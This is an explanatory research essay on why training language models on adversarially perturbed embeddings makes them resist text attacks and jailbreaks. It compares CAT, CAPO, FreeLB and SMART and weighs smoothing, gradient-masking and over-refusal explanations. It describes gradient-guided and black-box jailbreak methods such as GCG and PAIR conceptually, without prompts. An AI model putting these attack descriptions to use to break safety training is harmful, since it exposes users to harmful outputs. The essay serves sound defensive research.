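# Why training on adversarially perturbed embeddings makes language models harder to attack

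## Embeddings, gradient-based attacks and the question to be explained

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to attack by training it on inputs altered to make it fail. The method became established with image classifiers, where a change in pixel values too faint for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. One version for language models leaves the text unchanged but adds small worst-case changes to the vectors that represent it, and trains the model to give the right output anyway. Models trained this way often resist attacks on their text too, even though their training included no such attacks, and researchers have not settled why.

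The experiments study text classifiers and chat models. A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a film review, and an attacker tries to make it assign the wrong one. Many of the classifier experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers train chat models to answer requests but refuse harmful ones. An attack that tries to make a chat model give an answer it should have refused to give is called a jailbreak.

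### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token by its index in that vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each index with a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write this step as X = VZ. Each column of Z stands for one token in the text, with a 1 at that token's position in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. V is the embedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary entry, and X is the sequence of embeddings that the rest of the network operates on.

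The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is. For a classifier, it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each number increases slightly. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input and adjust the input to increase the loss.

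Following the gradient to raise the loss requires an input that can change by small amounts. Adding 0.001 to one coordinate of an embedding still lets the network compute an output, with a slightly different loss. Tokens are discrete, so nothing lies between token 4,017 and token 4,018, and the two may have unrelated meanings. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "robust" as an example. One could change a letter in it or replace it with a near-synonym, but neither is a small step in a direction known to raise the loss.

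The network treats the columns of Z as ordinary vectors, so one can compute a gradient for them too. But a small step along that gradient gives a blend of tokens that corresponds to no text. The gradient is therefore only a hint about which whole-token replacements might raise the loss, and an attacker has to run the model on the altered text to find out. The attacker can't feasibly try every combination, because a sentence of m words with n substitutes for each has (n+1)^m versions, which is more than 10^20 for twenty words and ten substitutes.

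### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what they need from the model and in what they change.

| Kind of attack | Example | What it uses | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding attack | PGD | Gradients with respect to the embeddings | The vectors |
| Gradient-guided token replacement | GCG | Gradients, then trials of candidate tokens | Tokens in a suffix added to the prompt |
| Score-based word substitution | TextFooler | The model's output probabilities | Words in the text |
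| Text-only rewriting | PAIR | The text that the model returns | The wording of the whole request |

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated gradient steps and after each one brings the perturbation back within an allowed length. It requires access to the model's internals, so a person typing into a chat window cannot use it. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also needs the gradients, but it produces text that anyone can type. TextFooler finds the words whose removal most changes a classifier's score and replaces them with words close in meaning. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, based on the target's replies. GCG, TextFooler and PAIR are text attacks. PGD and GCG are white-box attacks, which have full access to the network, while TextFooler and PAIR are black-box attacks, which have only its outputs.

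Researchers train on perturbed embeddings because generating them takes much less compute than generating text attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compared their method with R2D2, an earlier method that trains a chat model on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the network to produce one adversarial example, while an embedding attack needed 10 of each. In May 2026, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* still described training on text attacks as often impractical for this reason.

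Two measures recur in the results. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is, for a chat model, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer; for a classifier, it is the share of attacked texts on which the attack succeeds. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports both for BERT with ordinary training on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. The classifier labelled 94.5% of unaltered stories correctly. TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 19.1%, with an attack success rate of 79.6% and an average of 317 queries to the model per text.

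Such figures depend heavily on what the experimenter lets the attacker do. Li and colleagues capped the number of queries and allowed at most 50 substitutes per word. Their attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a news story, or 10% in the much longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset. Without such a limit, attackers sometimes change every word in a sentence. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to compare between papers.

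### The training objective

Adversarial training on embeddings tries to solve the following problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

In the formula, x is the sequence of embeddings for one training text and y is the correct output. Training adds a perturbation δ, which has the same shape as x, to the embeddings. The model f then outputs f(x + δ), and L is the loss of that output against y. The inner max selects the perturbation with the highest loss among those whose length ‖δ‖ is at most the radius ε. E averages this maximum loss over the training data, and the outer min adjusts the model's weights θ to make that average as small as possible.

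For a chat model, the inner part finds the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, and training then raises the probability of a safe answer under that perturbation. Researchers call this continuous adversarial training because embeddings, unlike tokens, vary continuously.

The formula does not specify how to measure the perturbation's length. Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues limit the total perturbation of the whole text. Xhonneux and colleagues instead give every token its own perturbation of length up to ε, and set ε in proportion to the average length of the model's embeddings. A radius of 0.1 can therefore allow perturbations of quite different sizes in two papers.

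In practice, the inner max is only approximated. Each training step runs an inner attack, usually a few steps of PGD, to search for a perturbation that causes a high loss, and then trains the model on whatever the attack finds. The training loss can therefore become low either because no such perturbation exists within the radius or because a few steps of PGD fail to find it.

### Two loss surfaces

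The input loss surface is the loss as a function of the embeddings, with the weights held fixed, while the weight loss surface is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data held fixed. The training objective acts directly on the input loss surface, because if the worst loss within ε of x is low, the loss cannot rise far near x. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes this effect of adversarial training as flattening the input loss surface.

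People often confuse the two, partly because "flat" is a desirable property of both. A flat weight loss surface tends to go with good performance on new data, but adversarial training can sharpen that surface while flattening the other. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, prove that it sharpens the weight loss surface for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. They measure sharpness by the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and find that at the optimum these grow in proportion to the length of the adversarial perturbation. The proof assumes that every training point sits at its own minimum of the loss, which is a strong assumption for real data, but the same trend appeared in their experiments with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier.

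*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tracked a similar image classifier through 200 passes over its training data. The weight loss surface stayed flat until about pass 103, when robustness on new images peaked, and became sharper afterwards. By the end, the network withstood attack on 84% of the training images and 43% of new ones. These amounts may not carry over to language models, but the definitions do, and a measurement of the weight loss surface is not evidence of what happens when an attacker perturbs the embeddings.

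### Two questions

The training protects the model against embedding attacks by exposing it to them. This explanation is incomplete because the inner attack used in training is weak by design. We still need to explain what changes in the model, and whether that change also protects it against embedding attacks that take more steps than the inner attack.

It is much less obvious why training on perturbed embeddings protects against text attacks, because the model trains on sequences of vectors, while a text attack is a sequence of token indices. Fu and Wang wrote in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026) that the mechanism "remains unknown" before offering their own theory.

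Zhu and colleagues remarked that an adversary working on embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one working on text, since it can make changes that no text produces. This holds only if the perturbation radius is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words, and a small perturbation may not reach any other token in the vocabulary. The remark also does not cover attacks that add text. A suffix of m tokens turns a prompt of n tokens into one of n + m, which no perturbation of the original n embeddings can do. The remark therefore does not fully answer the second question.

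The effect can be large. Fu and Wang found that continuous adversarial training of Mistral-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 74.6% to 7.4% and that of PAIR from 56.0% to 12.2%. The training also made Mistral much less useful. A judge model preferred its answers to those of a reference model on 91% of ordinary requests before the training and on 16% afterward. Llama-2-7B lost less usefulness but also gained less protection. GCG's success rate against it fell from 41.0% to 23.6%, while that of GCQ, another attack on tokens, rose from 5.6% to 8.0%.

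Results for classifiers are mixed as well. Li and colleagues found that ordinary BERT had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, and that PGD training raised this to 21.8% with a radius of 0.01 and 45.2% with a radius of 1. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of only 0.003, and TextFooler's success rate on film reviews rose from 80.6% to 94.7%, although another word-substitution attack became less successful. The radius is probably part of the reason for the difference, but the two studies differ in other ways too, and any explanation of the protection must also allow for the cases where it doesn't appear.

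### Five candidate explanations

The literature contains five main candidates.

- Smoothing: the training flattens the input loss surface around each text, which predicts that the loss rises slowly in every direction nearby and that protection weakens for attacks that end far from the original.
- Coverage of nearby words: the region within ε of an embedding takes in the embeddings of likely substitutes, or points that do equal damage, which predicts that protection grows with the radius until the substitutes lie inside and stays poor against added or rewritten text.
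- Shrinkage of sensitivity: the training scales down the model's response to its embeddings everywhere, which predicts protection that grows with the radius and extends to large changes, along with a duller response to changes that ought to matter.
- Gradient masking: successful attacks still exist but gradients or scores no longer point towards them, which predicts that attacks using neither will succeed where PGD, GCG or TextFooler fails.
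- Broader refusal: a chat model becomes readier to refuse in general, which predicts more refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) and offers no help with classifiers, which cannot refuse.

Masking is hard to dismiss in advance because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of it.

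More than one of the five explanations can be true of the same model. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a mixed case, in which accuracy is high under white-box attacks but only fair under black-box ones, and interprets it as real robustness with some masking. Smoothing and shrinkage are hard to tell apart on small changes, because both predict a small rise in the loss, but their predictions differ for large changes. A text-only attack such as PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, separates the explanations better. If masking or coverage were the whole explanation, PAIR should work about as well after the training as before, whereas shrinkage and broader refusal both predict that it should fail more often.

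## How the training works and what the perturbation contributes

### One training step

The methods in this family share one loop and differ mainly in how thoroughly they search for a perturbation and which loss they apply to it. For each batch of training texts, the program looks up the embeddings x and picks a starting perturbation δ, which is either zero or a small random vector. It runs the network on x + δ, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. One PGD step then updates δ as follows:

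δ ← Π( δ + α · g/‖g‖ )

Here g is the gradient and α is the step size. The projection Π shortens the new δ to length ε, without changing its direction, if it is longer than the radius ε, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After K such steps, the program holds δ constant, computes the loss at x + δ once more, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Then it discards δ, because the new weights require a new search.

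Suppose a text consists of a single token with the two-dimensional embedding x = (1.0, 0.5). The classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ and converts it to the correct label's probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The score is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss (minus the logarithm of the probability) of 0.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (−0.81, 1.08), and dividing it by its length gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8).

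With a radius of 0.1 and a step size of 0.08, the first step from zero gives δ = (−0.048, 0.064), whose length of 0.08 is within the radius. The second step gives (−0.096, 0.128), whose length of 0.16 exceeds the radius, so the projection multiplies it by 0.1/0.16 to give δ = (−0.06, 0.08). The perturbed embedding is (0.94, 0.58), the score falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. A weight update with learning rate 0.1 then changes the classifier's weights from (3, −4) to about (3.04, −3.98), which lowers the loss at the perturbed point to 0.457. Both steps point the same way because the score is linear. In a real network, the direction of the gradient varies from point to point, so PGD has to recompute it at every step.

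A perturbation's effect on the score depends on its direction as well as its length. The perturbation (0.08, 0.06) also has length 0.1, but it leaves the score at exactly 1.0 because it is at right angles to the gradient.

### From one gradient step to several

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) brought the method to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, to make classifiers more accurate. They applied it to the word embeddings of a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. They took a single step of the full radius, δ = ε · g/‖g‖, and added the loss at the perturbed point to the ordinary loss. They did not intend it as a defence, since a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

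A variant that Miyato and colleagues called virtual adversarial training penalises any change in the model's output, so it can also use unlabelled texts. On IMDB film reviews it reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They also tried random perturbations in place of the adversarial ones, and every adversarial version did better than every random one. Their explanation is that when a vector has thousands of coordinates, a random direction is nearly always almost at right angles to the gradient, like (0.08, 0.06) in the example. The comparison measured errors on ordinary texts, not resistance to attack.

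Replacing the single step with K smaller ones gives a stronger search, often called PGD-K or K-PGD. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which Zhu and colleagues estimate increases training time by about an order of magnitude. The backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. PGD-K uses the weight gradient only after the search is over, whereas Zhu and colleagues' method, FreeLB, averages the weight gradients from all K steps and then updates the weights once. The network therefore trains on K perturbed versions of each text, from the random starting point to the stronger perturbations found later.

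An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step on δ, so δ is adapted to weights that have already changed. FreeLB avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues also wanted to improve accuracy, and FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, returned to penalising a change of output. To the ordinary loss they add a term that measures the largest change in the model's output within the radius:

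max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x̃), f(x) )

For a classifier, D is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This term does not use the label, so it increases even when a perturbation moves the output from a wrong label to the right one. SMART uses one inner step and allows each coordinate to change by only 0.00001. For a text of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, the whole perturbation is then less than 0.003 long, whereas Li and colleagues used radii of 0.01 to 1 in their PGD training. SMART's perturbation is far too short to reach another word's embedding, so the penalty in effect measures how steeply the output changes right around the text.

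SMART improved BERT's accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 63.5% to 71.2%. It also includes a term that discourages large changes in the model's outputs between weight updates, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the perturbation.

A model with a single weight shows how the two losses differ. Altinisik and colleagues considered one that predicts y as θx, and worked out the best θ for a fixed perturbation δ:

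- Ordinary least squares: θ = Σxy / Σx²
- Penalty on a change of output: θ = Σxy / Σ(x² + δ²)
- Loss against the label at the perturbed point: θ = Σ(2xy + yδ) / Σ(x² + (x + δ)²)

The output penalty always makes θ smaller, because δ² appears only in the denominator. It therefore reduces the model's response to every change in the input, as the shrinkage explanation predicts. The label loss acts like adding a second copy of the data shifted by δ, and for a fixed δ it can increase or decrease θ.

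### The scale loophole

The effect of a given radius depends on the size of the embeddings. In the two-dimensional example, the worst perturbation lowers the score by the radius times the length of the weight vector, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights leaves every text's score unchanged, but the worst perturbation then lowers it by only 0.25. With a factor of 100, the drop is 0.005 and the perturbation is harmless.

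A model that trains its own embeddings could therefore satisfy the training objective by scaling them up, without becoming any harder to attack through text. Scaling increases the distance between two words' embeddings by the same factor, so swapping one word for the other changes the score as much as it did before.

Miyato and colleagues saw this problem and closed the loophole by normalising the embeddings. From each embedding v they subtract the average embedding of the vocabulary, and then divide by the standard deviation:

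v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

Both the average and the variance weight each word by its frequency in the training data. Multiplying every v by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, so v̄ is unchanged. Since the perturbation is added to v̄, the model cannot make it relatively smaller by scaling up v. FreeLB also trains the embedding matrix, but Zhu and colleagues do not require normalised embeddings, so their objective does not rule out this growth.

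In chat models, whether the loophole is available depends largely on which weights the training can change. Most of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Xhonneux and colleagues put LoRA on all linear layers. Software libraries usually treat the embedding table as a separate kind of layer, so the embeddings probably did not change. They also set ε in proportion to the average embedding length, which makes one radius comparable across models with differently scaled embeddings. This would not close the loophole by itself unless the program recomputed the average as the embeddings changed.

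*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists the matrices trained in a related method, latent adversarial training, which perturbs vectors inside the network as well as at its input. The list contains only attention and feed-forward matrices, so the embeddings could not grow. The internal vectors at layers 8, 16 and 24 still could, because the layers before them were trainable. Since the limit on the perturbation was fixed at 6.0, larger vectors would have made the perturbation smaller relative to them.

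Fu and Wang did train the embedding matrix, with a large LoRA module of rank 1,024, and kept ε at 0.05 throughout. Their models' embeddings could therefore have grown, making the perturbations relatively smaller. They also tracked the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. The mean of these values would rise if all the embeddings grew, but it changed by less than 2% on every model trained with ER-CAT, their modified version of the training. ER-CAT penalises the spread of the singular values, so this result may not hold for the unmodified version. Still, the training lasted only 60 weight updates, and growth in the embeddings seems unlikely to explain much of the protection.

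### The losses for chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues train on triples of a harmful request x, a safe answer y (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer ŷ. They include ŷ because the inner attack on a chat model targets a particular harmful answer. The attack takes ten steps, and each step moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

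CAT, the first of their two algorithms, then adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of three terms:

- Toward: −log f(y | x + δ), which is small when the model gives the safe answer under attack.
- Away: log f(ŷ | x + δ), which is small when the harmful answer is unlikely under attack.
- Utility: −log f(y′ | x′), the ordinary loss on a harmless request x′ and its answer y′, with no perturbation.

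The training data contain seven harmless conversations for every harmful request, to keep the model from refusing everything.

The away term has no lower limit. The logarithm of the harmful answer's probability keeps falling as that probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the total loss by making an already improbable answer even less probable. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, so Xhonneux and colleagues added thresholds, usually −5 for the away term and 0.5 for the toward term, to stop training from pushing either too far. The choice of thresholds affects the model's usefulness a good deal. Fu and Wang found that a judge model rated Vicuna-7B's answers above a reference model's on 77% of ordinary requests before training, 24% after CAT with thresholds of −5 and 0.5, and 37% with −3 and 1.

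CAPO, the other algorithm, needs no harmless data. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

Here f₀ is the model before training, which receives the request without the perturbation. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of the safe answer against the harmful one under attack are e² (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss rises again if h goes beyond 2, so CAPO has a built-in stopping point, whereas CAT needs thresholds.

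Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five chat models with two to seven billion parameters, and CAPO to the two smallest. They give the radius as 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length, but their list of settings gives 0.3 for CAT on the two smallest models. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark on which GCG succeeded.

| Model | Before training | After CAT | After CAPO |
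| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma (2B) | 70 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 87.5 | 17.5 | not trained |
| Zephyr (7B) | 75 | 5 | not trained |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 42.5 | 5 | not trained |

Each request counts for 2.5 points, so the gap between 5 and 0 for Phi-3-Mini is two requests. The reductions from the original models are much too large to be due to chance in a small sample, except perhaps for Phi-3-Mini, since GCG broke the original model on only ten requests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 0.2 to 3.6 points.

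How much protection CAT gives depends on the details of the training. With Fu and Wang's version, GCG succeeded 23.6% of the time on a Llama-2 model of the same size. They used looser thresholds, an absolute radius and LoRA on fewer kinds of matrices, and any of these could explain the result. In their experiments with Vicuna-7B, models trained with CAT also rapidly became less useful as the radius rose from 0 to 0.1.

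### Training cost

Training on perturbed embeddings takes less compute than R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, almost entirely because its inner attack needs fewer forward passes. R2D2 runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes, plus one additional pass, at each of GCG's five steps. That makes 2,565 forward passes per adversarial example, compared with ten for an embedding attack. On a single A100 GPU with Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds for one R2D2 weight update and 3.2 seconds for one of theirs, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

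The paper's overall figure of 299 times less computation than R2D2 is the ratio for CAPO, which took 552,960 passes in total against R2D2's 165,632,000. CAT took 234,000, about 708 times fewer than R2D2. CAPO needs more passes than CAT, despite running for fewer updates, because all 64 examples in each of its batches are harmful requests that need an attack, compared with eight in a CAT batch.

Counting passes exaggerates the practical saving because a processor can run many of R2D2's candidates in parallel. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with perturbations of both the embeddings and the internal vectors. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many hours of processor time.

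The saving in computation is still large enough to let a small research group run adversarial training that it otherwise couldn't. Fu and Wang's CAT runs took less than 17 minutes for each of six models. The saving also leaves time to add some text attacks back in, as a 2025 method called MixAT does. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes MixAT's running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO.

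### Training without the attack

To test whether fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals protects a chat model without any perturbation, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but left out the inner attack. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points (one request in 40), compared with 52.5 points when the inner attack was included. For Phi-3-Mini, the rate rose by 2.5 points without the inner attack and fell by 25 with it. A single-step inner attack was enough to restore the protection in Gemma.

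This is good evidence that the perturbation is responsible for CAPO's robustness, at least for the two smallest models and against GCG. It is weaker evidence about CAT, because the control used CAPO's loss. Without an attack, that loss requires only a modest shift in the odds of refusal on requests that the model may already refuse.

The refusal training that Sheshadri and colleagues used as a baseline has toward and away terms but no perturbation, which makes it a closer match for CAT without the attack. On Llama-3-8B, that baseline alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. Adding perturbations of the embeddings and four internal layers cut it to 0.9%, so most of the reduction came from the refusal training. Refusal training alone did not reduce PAIR's success rate, which went from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding the perturbations brought it down to 3.3%. Because the perturbations were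 applied to internal layers too, the experiment does not show how much perturbing the embeddings contributed.

The two studies used different models, training requests and losses. I think the losses matter most, because the toward and away terms keep pushing the model towards refusal well past the point where CAPO meets its target.

Removing the perturbation entirely also doesn't test whether random vectors of the same length would protect a chat model as well as adversarial ones. The comparison by Miyato and colleagues suggests they would not, but it measured the accuracy of a much smaller classifier on ordinary reviews.

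## Smoothing of the loss surface

Part of the smoothing explanation follows from the training objective by calculus, namely that the training flattens the input loss surface around each text. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models are smoother and whether the smoothness is what protects them, and the cleanest ones used image classifiers.

### Slope and curvature

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and H the matrix of second derivatives. For a small perturbation δ,

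L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Among all perturbations of length ε, the term g·δ is largest when δ points along g, where it equals ε‖g‖. Curvature hardly alters this choice of direction, because turning δ slightly away from g to exploit it changes the loss only by an amount of order ε³. The worst loss within the radius is therefore about

L(x) + ε‖g‖ + ½ ε²κ

where κ = gᵀHg/‖g‖² is the curvature along the gradient. Adversarial training minimises the average of this quantity, so it penalises the slope in proportion to the radius and the curvature in proportion to the radius squared. In CAT, where every token has its own perturbation of length up to ε, the slope term becomes ε times the sum of the tokens' separate gradient lengths.

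For example, a classifier with two labels and one linear score has loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score in favour of the correct label. At a margin of 1, the clean loss is 0.313. If the weight vector has length 2, a perturbation of length ε = 0.1 can lower the margin by at most 0.2, so the exact worst loss is log(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.371. The slope is 0.269 × 2 = 0.538, which gives a first-order estimate of 0.313 + 0.054 = 0.367. The curvature is 0.197 × 4 = 0.786, and half of that times ε² adds 0.004, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap.

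The attacker in this example changes the label by reducing the margin to zero, which takes a perturbation of length 0.5. If training halves the length of the weight vector but keeps the margin at 1, the slope falls by half. Each step then gains about half as much, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. In a text attack, each step is a word swap, which moves the word's embedding by some vector d and raises the loss by roughly g·d. A smaller gradient g therefore means that the attacker needs more swaps, possibly more than the rules of the attack allow.

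A smaller slope does not always mean a longer distance. Halving both the weights and the margin reduces the slope to 0.38 but leaves the distance at 0.5. The training objective discourages this change because it raises the clean loss to 0.474. Multiplying both by ten saturates the output, which reduces the slope almost to zero but again leaves the distance at 0.5.

The distance itself depends on curvature as well as slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, assumed that the quadratic approximation holds and derived bounds on the shortest perturbation that fools a classifier. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The shortest fooling perturbation then has length at least

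(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

This bound falls as the slope or the curvature grows. In the example, the label changes at a loss of log 2 = 0.693, so c is 0.380. If the surface were straight, the attacker would have to travel 0.380/0.538 = 0.71. The surface bends upwards, which shortens the distance. With the curvature included, the formula gives 0.51, close to the true distance of 0.5.

### Straight surfaces and informative gradients

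A surface can be steep and perfectly straight, or nearly level at one point and steep a short distance away. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured straightness by the largest error that a linear prediction makes within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |

In the logistic example, γ is about 0.004. A perturbation δ within the radius can change the loss by at most |g·δ| + γ, by the definition of γ. If the slope and γ are both small, the loss stays close to its clean value everywhere within ε.

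If γ is small, the gradient at x also predicts the loss well across the whole region, so a single step along it finds nearly the worst perturbation. Genuine smoothing should therefore make simple attacks work almost as well as elaborate ones, which is the opposite of what gradient masking does.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed this in an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An attack with a single gradient step reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 38.0%, and PGD with 20 steps reduced it to 0.2%. After a few more passes of training on adversarial images, accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under PGD. The extra steps therefore lowered accuracy by about 4 points, compared with about 38 before. The eigenvalues of H, measured at 100 test images, also fell sharply.

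A straighter loss surface helps GCG because the gradient ranks candidate tokens more accurately. But if the slope has also fallen, each token replacement lowers the attack's loss by less. Smoothing can reduce GCG's success only if the second effect outweighs the first.

Adversarial training with a weak inner attack can leave the loss surface so curved that a few gradient steps fail to find the damaging perturbations. Qin and colleagues trained image classifiers with inner attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps and measured γ throughout training. It was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more.

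The same threshold may not apply to language models. Training with a single-step inner attack was enough to protect Gemma against GCG, so either Gemma's loss surface stayed close to linear or its curvature did not matter much to an attack on tokens.

### Measurements in language models

Among these studies, Zhu and colleagues measured the input loss surface of language models most carefully. They trained RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, separately with ordinary training, PGD and FreeLB, then searched for the largest rise in loss near each text. They used only texts that all the models labelled correctly: 227 from RTE, 850 from CoLA (a test of whether a sentence is grammatical) and 355 from MRPC (a test of whether two sentences mean the same).

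For each text, they started with a radius slightly above the one used in training and reduced it until the FreeLB model withstood a 2,000-step PGD attack. This choice favours FreeLB, so they repeated the measurement with radii set using the PGD-trained model, and the results hardly changed. They also checked the search by starting it from 100 random points. It reached almost the same value every time, which would be unlikely on a very rugged surface.

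The table gives the median clean loss and the median largest rise, with radii set by the FreeLB model. The last column gives their ratio.

| Task | Training | Clean loss | Largest rise | Rise ÷ clean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | Ordinary | 0.00045 | 0.00051 | 1.1 |
| RTE | PGD | 0.00062 | 0.00047 | 0.8 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 0.00041 | 0.00030 | 0.7 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 0.00052 | 0.00061 | 1.2 |
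| CoLA | PGD | 0.04361 | 0.01282 | 0.3 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 0.00072 | 0.00014 | 0.2 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 0.0019 | 0.0102 | 5.4 |
| MRPC | PGD | 0.0054 | 0.0057 | 1.1 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 0.0027 | 0.0036 | 1.3 |

FreeLB has the smallest rise in loss on all three tasks, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as greater robustness in the embedding space. Compared with ordinary training, PGD training has a slightly smaller rise on RTE, a smaller rise on MRPC, and a rise 21 times as large on CoLA.

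The CoLA figure is misleading because the PGD model's clean loss on that task is 84 times the ordinary model's. When a two-label classifier is confident, its loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin, so the same fall in margin raises the loss more for a less confident model. Dividing the rise by the clean loss removes most of this effect. By this rough measure, which uses medians rather than individual texts, both kinds of adversarial training give a smoother loss surface than ordinary training on every task, and FreeLB is not consistently smoother than PGD.

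These losses are also all very small. A loss of 0.001 means that the model gives the right label a probability of 99.9%. The measurement therefore describes the surface only where the model is in no danger of making an error. Zhu and colleagues did not run text attacks to test whether the smoother models resisted them better.

Two studies of BERT report both the loss surface and the results of text attacks. In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and plotted the loss against the size of the noise. The loss changed more gradually for adversarially trained models than for ordinary BERT. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted the loss along two random directions for FreeLB++, an enhanced version of FreeLB. As they raised the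 number of inner steps from 5 to 10 to 15, the surface became flatter and accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 27.5% to 33.8% to 36.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.1%.

The smoothing explanation predicts this correlation, but a random direction is a poor probe because the loss can look flat along it and still rise steeply in the direction an attacker would choose. Flatter plots also did not always mean more robustness. Xu and colleagues propose a method that also perturbs the weights. With it, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 36.8% at 5 steps to 42.6% at 10, then fell to 38.4% at 15, although the surface was still getting flatter. They attribute the fall to over-smoothing.

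Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) also provide some evidence about slope in chat models in *Gradient Cuff*. They studied the refusal loss, which is the probability that a model does not refuse a request, and estimated it by sampling several answers and counting those without a refusal phrase. To estimate its gradient, they added the same random vector to every token's embedding, measured the change in refusal loss, and repeated this with other vectors. In Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, the gradient tended to be larger for malicious requests than for harmless ones. Rejecting requests with a low refusal loss or a large gradient cut the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks on Vicuna from 76.7% to 25.7%.

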